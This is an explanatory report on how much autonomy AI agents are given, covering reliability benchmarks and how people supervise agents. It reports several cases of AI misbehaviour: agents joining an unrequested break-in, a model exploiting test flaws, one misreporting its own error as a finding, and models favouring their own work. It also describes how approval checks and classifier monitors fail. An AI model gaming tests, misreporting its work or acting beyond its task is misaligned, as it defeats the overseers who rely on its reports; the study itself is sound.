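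These are medians of very wide ranges, from a model of unprecedented events, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. The comparison between them is more useful. Repeatedly limiting how companies use new models delays progress much more than starting one training run late.

In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can lose much of its lead through a delay that barely changes when the industry reaches a dangerous capability. Anthropic said the pause was also meant to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions) and to make the finished model harder to steal. Six weeks might be enough for useful work on both, and a count of the days of delay would not include that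 work.

Limits on release can't replace limits on training and internal use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a developer's own evaluation, so a ban on selling them would not have prevented the break-in. Slowing frontier development also does little about agents that already have too many permissions. An international agreement drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, would halt dangerous advances but preserve access to safe, current AI applications.

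### Losses that nobody can undo

Both views rest in large part on the possibility of catastrophe. Learning from use depends on people surviving a mistake and doing better next time. If a failure killed a large part of humanity, or left people permanently unable to control AI, nobody could apply the lesson.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent could save electricity companies $1 billion a year but has a 1% chance of containing a hidden fault that would soon cause damage. Another year of testing would have a 50% chance of finding any such fault. If the fault would cause $20 billion of repairable damage, waiting would cost $1 billion in lost savings and avoid an expected loss of only $100 million, so it is better to deploy the agent now and repair any damage. If the fault would cause a permanent loss worth $1 trillion, the same wait would avoid an expected loss of $5 billion and clearly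 be worthwhile. Permanent losses tend to be this large because they include everything of value that would have followed.

The answer still depends on the 1% chance of a fault. If that chance were below 0.2%, starting now would be better, even with the trillion-dollar loss. No trial can settle which figure is right, because even a single failure is what everyone wants to avoid. Supporters of wide deployment and supporters of a slowdown disagree mainly about this probability.

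Narayanan and Kapoor ask for a stronger justification when a measure acts on harms nobody has demonstrated. Supporters of a slowdown can reply that society has to prevent irreversible harms before they are demonstrated. But that reply alone would justify blocking almost anything, because people can imagine a catastrophe from most technologies, so supporters also need some evidence of how the harm would happen. The break-in provides some, since agents cooperated in attacks that nobody had asked for, but it is a forecast that such behavior would lead to a worldwide disaster. Even the disaster Amodei describes might be repairable, at enormous cost.

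Delay can also cause permanent losses, since setting medical research back a year would mean more deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to speed up such cures. The risk of such losses is a good reason to prefer narrow restrictions. The argument from irreversible harm is strong for agents that control power grids or weapons, or that build their own successors, but it barely applies to agents that book flights.

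### If others carry on

A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Each lab might prefer that all slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, so they all continue. According to the news site Parameter, Anthropic has conceded that a slowdown could increase the overall risk if it let less safety-conscious competitors catch up.

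Limits on autonomy have the same problem. A traveller who dislikes approving each payment in ChatGPT Agent can switch to Comet. If customers do switch, OpenAI's caution protects those who stay but prevents fewer unsupervised purchases than it appears to.

Amodei responds by calling for legislation: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but VandeHei and Allen note that no new laws or real enforcement had followed by early December.

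An American law would not bind Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are rarely more than six to 12 months behind. Lifland thinks that lead is too short for a purely domestic plan to work, because making superintelligence safe would probably take many years. Scher and colleagues therefore propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. It would include ways to verify compliance, because the two governments don't trust each other. Washington and Beijing have begun to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but that is far less than Scher and colleagues propose.

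Rules about how organisations use agents are harder to escape than rules about how labs develop models. If British law required a bank's staff to approve large transfers, the bank would have to comply whether its agent ran on an American model or a Chinese one. Countries can adopt limits on autonomy one at a time, at some cost to their own businesses, whereas slowing frontier development requires nearly every leading developer to take part.

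### Whether the rules would favour large companies

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies shape an industry's rules for their own benefit. In remarks quoted by VandeHei and Allen, he wrote that risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had already told the labs in September to slow down voluntarily if they were worried. Sacks prefers product liability to a system of official approvals as a way to discipline AI companies.

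Anthropic's financial interests are a reason to examine its proposals closely, though a rule that benefits the company can still be right. Scientific American noted that an earlier call from the company for a way to pause AI development came days after it filed confidentially to go public. When Amodei announced the training delay, the shares rose by about 7%, so investors did not see it as much of a sacrifice. Some of the plan's critics think it is too weak. Lifland wants a full pause, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's idea of a high safety standard "woefully inadequate".

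Lawmakers could answer much of Sacks's complaint by applying the rules only to the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to train. But the rules would then not cover the smaller models that safety advocates also worry about, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. The costs Sacks describes are a real objection to requiring the same audits for those models.

Liability alone is a poor remedy for catastrophe, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. Beyond that point, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to be careful. Amodei wants regulation in addition to existing liability, and says complying with the new rules should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

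Limits on autonomy would give large companies less of an advantage than audits would. A start-up can add an approval button to its agent about as cheaply as Anthropic can, although its customers will still have to pay someone to approve the agent's actions.

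## Whether agents are reliable enough for the autonomy they are given

An agent that works alone has to get a long series of steps right, so small error rates add up quickly. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it completes about 90% of such tasks. To complete 99% of them, it would have to succeed at each step 99.99% of the time.

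Claude Code sometimes takes more than 100 actions on a single instruction. An agent with a 99% chance of success at each step gets through ten steps without a failure about 90% of the time, which may help explain why most of the business agents in Pan and colleagues' survey ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### When errors add up

The calculation assumes that any wrong step ruins the task, that errors are independent, and that the agent never repairs one. Real agents often repair their errors. A command that fails usually produces an error message, and the agent can try something else. If an agent with 99% success per step repairs half its errors, it completes 61% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. If it repairs nine in ten, it completes 90%, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none.

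An agent can only repair an error if something reveals it. An airline's website will reject 31 February, but it will accept 3 April from an agent that should have entered 4 March. The agents that rewrote Bun could fix many of their own mistakes because Bun's tests exposed them. Some mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person, can't be undone even if the agent notices at once.

Errors tend to cluster in certain tasks. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets 2% of steps wrong on the other half. Its average error rate is 1% per step. If each task has 100 steps, it completes all of the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, or 57% overall, compared with 37% if every step had a 1% chance of error. This is much better for the agent's owner, particularly if the owner can tell in advance which tasks are hard.

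The step-by-step arithmetic therefore predicts a particular agent's performance poorly, because nobody knows how many errors the agent will repair or how those errors will cluster. Evaluators avoid this problem by measuring success on whole tasks.

### Tasks that take a person a day

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on every task six times and fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which generally falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve crosses 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

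In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons, the length of tasks AI agents can complete, were doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model of March 2025. METR's earlier task set gave a doubling time of about 129 days, or a little over four months (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*), and progress on these tasks does not appear to be slowing.

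The trend in time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

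Cheating is a bigger problem for individual results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests so often that METR declined to endorse any figure for it. Metavert lists three possible figures: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. It compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. Its November update added some work that requires judgement. In one exercise, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom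 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### From half the time to 99% of the time

Before letting an agent work alone, a deployer needs to know how long a task can be before its success rate drops below, say, 99%. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate this. Ord's model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Success then declines like a radioactive substance with a fixed half-life:

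*chance of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/T)*

Here *T* is the time horizon. An agent succeeds 50% of the time on tasks as long as the horizon, 25% on tasks twice as long, and about 71% on tasks half as long. With a 27-hour horizon, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to 8.7 hours and 90% on tasks of up to 4.1 hours. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about 23 minutes or less, and 99.9% only on tasks of little more than two minutes.

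These figures are extrapolations, and METR has not measured a 99% horizon for any model. Doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If mistakes in the answer key made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 98%.

METR publishes 80% horizons, which allow a partial check of Ord's model. The table compares the 80% horizons that Metavert took from METR's data file in October 2026 with those the model predicts from the corresponding 50% horizons.

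| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, METR's estimate | 80% horizon, Ord's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 114 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 124 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 232 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 186 minutes | 336 minutes |

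METR's estimates are shorter than Ord's in all six cases, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.3. The margins of error are wide and include Ord's figure for some of the AI models, but all six estimates are unlikely to be shorter by chance. Ord's model therefore seems to overestimate how reliable agents are on short tasks.

Assuming a constant failure rate also seems to underestimate how often agents succeed at long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often agents completed OpenAI researchers' tasks without human help. In October 2026, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Under a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so agents should have completed only about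 21% of the longer tasks.

Both discrepancies probably arise because tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty. An agent fails early on tasks that don't suit it, which lowers its success rate even on short tasks, and keeps going for a long time on tasks that do. METR found this pattern in tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. An agent running GPT-5, whose horizon was in that range, succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

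The 23-minute figure is probably too long, then, but a better one is hard to find. Extending METR's fitted curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about three and a half minutes for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 15 on Ord's model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 of METR's tasks and found that, between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the models. This is a reason to distrust both estimates, because if success barely changes over that range, a tiny difference in reliability could move the 99% horizon from one end of it to the other. For short tasks, a deployer can probably learn more from the kind of task than from its length.

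OpenAI's figures vary just as much by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Overall, they were about half as likely to finish a two-to-four-hour task as the 27-hour horizon might suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, infers from the same data that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

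Naam contrasts this with a benchmark figure of 26.7 hours, more than 130 times as long. That comparison is unfair to METR, because the 26.7 hours is Naam's own reconstruction from a general index of AI ability, and the longest 80% horizon in METR's data file was about three hours. OpenAI's researchers may also have given agents some tasks that nobody could have finished. But even a 15-fold gap is a good reason not to use METR's horizons as a guide to how long an agent can safely work alone in an ordinary office. In the same data, success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, so agents are also improving quickly at real work, though from a lower base.

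### Measuring reliability separately

An agent's success rate reflects both which cases it can handle and how consistently it handles them. Suppose two refund agents each decide 60% of cases correctly. One always gets the same cases right, so the shop can learn which ones to give it. The other has a 60% chance of being right on every case, so it might approve a claim in the morning and refuse an identical one in the afternoon.

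Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such differences in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The six-person team at Princeton University includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who also wrote the main case for wide deployment. The team took four aspects of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined 12 measures for them. The first version appeared in February 2026. A later revision for a machine learning conference covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and corrects a mistake in the earlier calculation of consistency.

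The team tested agents on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors, such as wrong entries in the answer key. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, and then again with reworded requests, failing tools and changed data formats.

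| Aspect | How the team measured it | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether five attempts at a task have the same outcome, use similar actions and cost about the same | Little improvement |
| Robustness | How much accuracy drops when tools fail, data formats change or the user rewords the request | Already near the maximum for failures and formats, with modest gains on rewording |
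| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Confidence closer to the true success rate, but uneven progress in telling right answers from wrong ones |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly, as judged by another model | Clearly fewer violations |

The outcome consistency score for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. With five attempts, five successes or five failures give the maximum score of 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score because Rabanser and colleagues wanted to separate consistency from ability. Scores were low across all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more between attempts.

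An unreliable agent can still produce an impressive demonstration because its results vary between attempts. If it has a 70% chance of success on each attempt, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 17% chance of succeeding all five times. A developer can pick the best attempt to show, but a customer needs the agent to book the right flight every time, so the 17% figure is closer to the customer's experience.

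The results on predictability matter most for autonomy, because an agent that can predict when it is likely to fail can hand those cases to a person. Suppose an agent reports 80% confidence on every task and is right 80% of the time. Its confidence is accurate on average but useless for deciding which tasks to check. Newer models were much better at matching their average confidence to their success rate. They also got better at giving correct results higher confidence than incorrect ones on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse.

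The team combined consistency, robustness and predictability into a single score. Over 24 months, that score rose moderately on τ-bench and showed almost no gain on GAIA, although accuracy had risen a great deal. They left safety out because an average would hide rare, severe failures. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds.

The combined score probably understates progress that customers would notice. Consistency makes up a third of the score, and only a third of the consistency measure concerns whether the agent gets the same outcome. The other two-thirds cover whether it takes similar steps and uses similar resources. A traveller wouldn't care whether a booking agent checks prices before or after dates, though an auditor might. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of measures is partly subjective, and that two sets of tasks, each with a single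 scaffold, are a narrow sample. The separate findings on outcomes, rewording and confidence are more useful than the combined score.

The sample is also too small to establish high reliability. Five attempts at each of 26 tasks make 130 runs. Even if all of them succeeded, the rule used for the refund agent would only rule out an error rate above about 2%, and this assumes that repeated attempts at the same task are independent.

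Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements increase with autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if a person checks its output before it takes effect, but without that check each failure has real consequences. They think this explains why coding assistants became popular before they were reliable. They propose that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to live use. This would be a more precise test for expanding autonomy in stages than an absence of complaints.

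Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability will not take care of itself as models become more capable. They accept that an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep moving to harder tasks as models improve. This argument is sound for work at the limit of what agents can do, but weaker for simple, repetitive jobs. If an agent gets 99.99% of password resets right, a deployer has little need to know whether the remaining failures are random.

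### Guessing instead of stopping

An agent that lacks a fact can look it up, ask someone or guess. A guess is hard to catch, because a made-up booking reference looks just like a real one. The firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess, using a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience that lets them decline to answer. To calculate a model's "hallucination rate", the firm takes the questions the model failed to answer correctly and works out the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know.

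The rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so it is easy to misread. A model that knew 90% of the answers and guessed on 60% of the rest would be wrong on 6% of all questions. One that knew 40% and guessed on 12% of the rest would be wrong on about 7% and would decline to answer more than half. Neither rate measures how well an agent would do with a search tool, which might supply most of the missing facts.

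Which model is better for a deployer depends partly on the level of autonomy. At L3, an agent that signals that it doesn't know something can ask the user, so a cautious model takes a little more time but prevents errors. At L5, no user is waiting to answer, so the agent has to find the fact, abandon the task or guess. If the developer rewards only completed tasks, the agent has an incentive to guess.

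### Agents doing real jobs

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models as agents on 11 realistic tasks based on its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this still means a failed task. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

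A minor mistake can spoil a long task. In one small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the word limit for their answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the final report might well have believed it.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index of AI ability. Models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, which suggests that agents may be unreliable at checking their own work.

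These tests set a high bar. A single organisation chose the tasks and judged the results, and a draft that meets 82% of the requirements can still save someone hours. Epoch had also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that job. Quality can therefore rise steadily with little effect on how much work an organisation hands over, until the agent's work on a task meets the standard and the organisation hands that task over quite suddenly.

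Agents' scores on other tests of whole jobs are low but rising. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects that an agent completes to a standard a paying client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5% when the index began and 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that in simulated nine-hour workdays with company rules to follow, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6%, while 13 of the 18 models tested stayed below 20%. Because scores differ so much between models, results for the specific model a deployer chooses can be more informative than general statements about agents.

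Models also make different kinds of mistakes as they improve. In a set of 91 office tasks from Artificial Analysis, weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details scattered across several documents, according to The Decoder. The best model fully solved only 3% of the tasks. A missing file is easy to spot, but finding a missed detail may mean redoing much of the work. In the formula for expected harm, a better model can therefore lower the error rate but raise the share of errors that nobody catches.

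### Fast gains in ability, slow gains in consistency

METR's time horizons have kept doubling while the Princeton team's reliability scores have stayed nearly flat because the two measure different things. As a model improves, tasks at the edge of its ability come well within it, and the model completes them more reliably. METR's 80% horizons reflect this, and they have grown about as fast as its 50% horizons. The Princeton measures mostly remove the effect of ability, so they show that agents remain erratic on the tasks they sometimes fail.

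Supporters of wide deployment can expect agents to become reliable at today's tasks soon. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If that is right, Ord's estimate of the 99% horizon would grow from 23 minutes to 27 hours in 22 months at the current pace, after about six doublings. Starting from the shorter estimate that METR's curve gives would add less than a year.

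The forecast holds for a fixed task, but deployers may give agents longer tasks as they improve. If a company moves its agent from 20-minute jobs to day-long ones as soon as the agent can do them half the time, it will see as many failures as before, and each will involve more work and wider permissions. This is a reason to extend autonomy in stages, based on each deployer's own error rates. Results differ so much between models and kinds of work that a general benchmark can't show whether a particular agent is ready.

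People who would withhold high autonomy put more weight on unpredictable failures. They can point out that a harmless failure and a deleted database count equally in a time horizon, and that very rare disasters barely affect it. A longer horizon is therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely be given access to critical systems.

Agents seem reliable enough for a good deal of work at L2 and L3, and for some at L4 and L5 where tests expose errors and the deployer can undo them. The evidence doesn't support letting a general-purpose browser agent use someone's card and passwords unobserved, which is roughly how companies already sell some of them. Even at 99% success, an agent that booked flights for a million customers would get 10,000 bookings wrong. If it could recognise the 3% of requests most likely to go wrong and ask about those, it might prevent most of the errors while interrupting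 few travellers. Newer models distinguish likely successes from likely failures better than older ones in τ-bench's airline simulation, but not on GAIA's more open-ended tasks.

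## Whether people can supervise agents at scale

In the invented example of 10,000 agents, supervisors had to catch about two-thirds of harmful errors for the fleet to break even. Recent evidence suggests that people catch a much smaller share when they approve actions one at a time, although they examine some kinds of request much more carefully than others.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

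A person can supervise an agent by approving each action before it happens, by watching the agent work and interrupting it, or by reviewing its actions afterwards. Someone using an agent to book a flight might confirm every click, glance at the screen now and then, or read the itinerary once the agent has paid.

| Kind of supervision | Cost in attention as agents multiply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
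| Approving each action | Grows with the number of actions, and each request interrupts other work | People begin to approve by reflex |
| Watching and interrupting | Grows with the time agents spend working, and one person can follow only a few at once | An action may be over before anyone notices it |
| Reviewing afterwards | Grows with the amount of output, though a reviewer can check a sample and choose when | Comes too late for actions that nobody can undo |

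The 10,000 agents took a million actions a day. If a person spent 15 seconds approving each one, the approvals would take about 4,200 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 500 people.

By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Waiting for human input also accounted for 80% of delays in Claude sessions, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Few companies use agents this heavily, so most will not yet face these problems.

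Developers usually combine several kinds of supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. Of these users, 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions and 57% watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary, but only 20% logged or audited its actions. Although 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 63% found at least half of the survey's ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The hardest activity was understanding code they had not written.

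### How people supervise Claude Code

The fullest figures on what people do in practice come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on two sources. The first is Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, but this is a single product used mostly for programming. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. The sample covered thousands of customers, but the researchers saw each call in isolation, so they could not reconstruct whole jobs.

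They measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn stayed near 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth reflects what the most ambitious users were doing and is weak evidence about typical use. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled within weeks and newcomers gave the agent smaller tasks.

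Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people finding a setting they preferred from the start.

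The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while requests for approval or confirmation made up 11%. With good questions, the user doesn't have to watch for the moment when the agent needs help, but the researchers did not establish whether Claude stopped at the right moments.

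In the public API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

These figures are less reassuring than they look. Claude made the classifications, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. Their checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so they treat the estimates of involvement as upper bounds, though some customers may have had staff review the work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it. The researchers could not always tell real actions from tests. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where results are unusually easy to check, and all of them came from one company's models. The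 irreversible actions, though only 0.8% of the sample, number about 8,000.

Anthropic does not appear to have repeated the whole study. Its later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions builds on this work but mainly covers how people and the agent divide decisions. In September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposed that the public should be able to track how well people oversee agents inside AI companies, and it released a first set of its own figures.

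### The deployment overhang

Anthropic gives three pieces of evidence for a deployment overhang, meaning that users give models less autonomy than the models can handle. First, the longest turns grew steadily across model releases. If capability alone set their length, they should have jumped with each release. The steady growth suggests that users were gradually learning to trust the agent or giving it more ambitious work.

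Anthropic also compares the longest turns with METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes, while the horizon was nearly five hours. The researchers acknowledge that the two figures are not directly comparable. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and an agent working seven times as fast would finish a five-hour task in 42 minutes. The five-hour figure is also for a success rate of only 50%. At 80%, the same model's horizon was under an hour, so users who stopped well short of five hours may have judged the model correctly.

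The third piece of evidence comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This shows that people can give an agent more freedom and get better results. But better models would produce the same pattern because they need less help, so employees may not have been holding back a model that was already capable enough.

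The argument is strongest for work where tests expose mistakes, because users can find out with little trouble whether giving an agent more autonomy works. It is much weaker for sending emails or making payments.

### When approval becomes routine

More worryingly, the same data also suggest that people supervise agents less on harder tasks. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic thinks this is likely because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and because complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more independence. Both explanations are plausible, but neither makes mistakes on those tasks less likely or less serious.

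More frequent interruptions are only weak evidence of good supervision, because counting them doesn't show how many errors people missed. The Decoder points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, which may be sensible if most turns go well.

Testing whether people catch an agent's errors requires planting some. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which a research company paid 1,053 testers to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

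If people caught 13.6% of the hypothetical fleet's 500 harmful errors each day, 432 would get through and the loss would be about $1.6 million. Real developers may catch more than the testers, who had no code or customers of their own to protect. Still, 13.6% is so far below two-thirds that routine approval seems inadequate as a safeguard by itself.

Data on the use of Claude Code support this. Users approve 97% of requests for individual actions, which would be reasonable if nearly all the requests were safe. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so people evidently exercise judgement when they can see what the agent intends to achieve. A quarter of interactive sessions also begin in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

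Since August, Anthropic has been replacing manual approval with "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier examines each action and blocks risky ones. In this experiment, the classifier caught 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the total only to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product and benefits when agents run longer without interruption, so other researchers should repeat the test. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, the company also found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work. An automated check can also miss the same problems as the agent it checks, especially when one company makes both. Anthropic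 still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action this way. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%, not significantly different from the 67% among everyone else. Checking finished code doesn't reveal everything an agent did to produce it. For example, the agent might have read a file of passwords without leaving a trace in the code.

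Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reports from volunteers, and a quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar, harmless action. Still, warnings or training alone seem unlikely to solve the problem.

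*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, actions went ahead under automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request did not give the user enough information to decide. It typically showed a command but not which files the command would change.

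Routine approval also weakens the evidence companies use to expand an agent's autonomy in steps. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what agents may do, described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. If a company widens an agent's permissions because staff approved its last 300 proposals, it may be relying on approvals that tired staff gave without checking. The refund shop avoids this because its employees decide a sample of cases before they see the agent's draft.

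### Why attention fades

Researchers studied this problem in other kinds of automation long before AI agents existed. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its human operator is to take over when it fails. The operator gets out of practice and stops following closely what the system is doing.

More reliable agents can be harder to supervise. If an agent takes 100 actions a day and makes one harmful error in every 1,000, its supervisor has one error to catch every ten days on average. If the error rate halves, the supervisor has one to catch every 20 days, among 2,000 actions. The agent is safer, but the supervisor has even less reason to expect that the next action up for approval is harmful.

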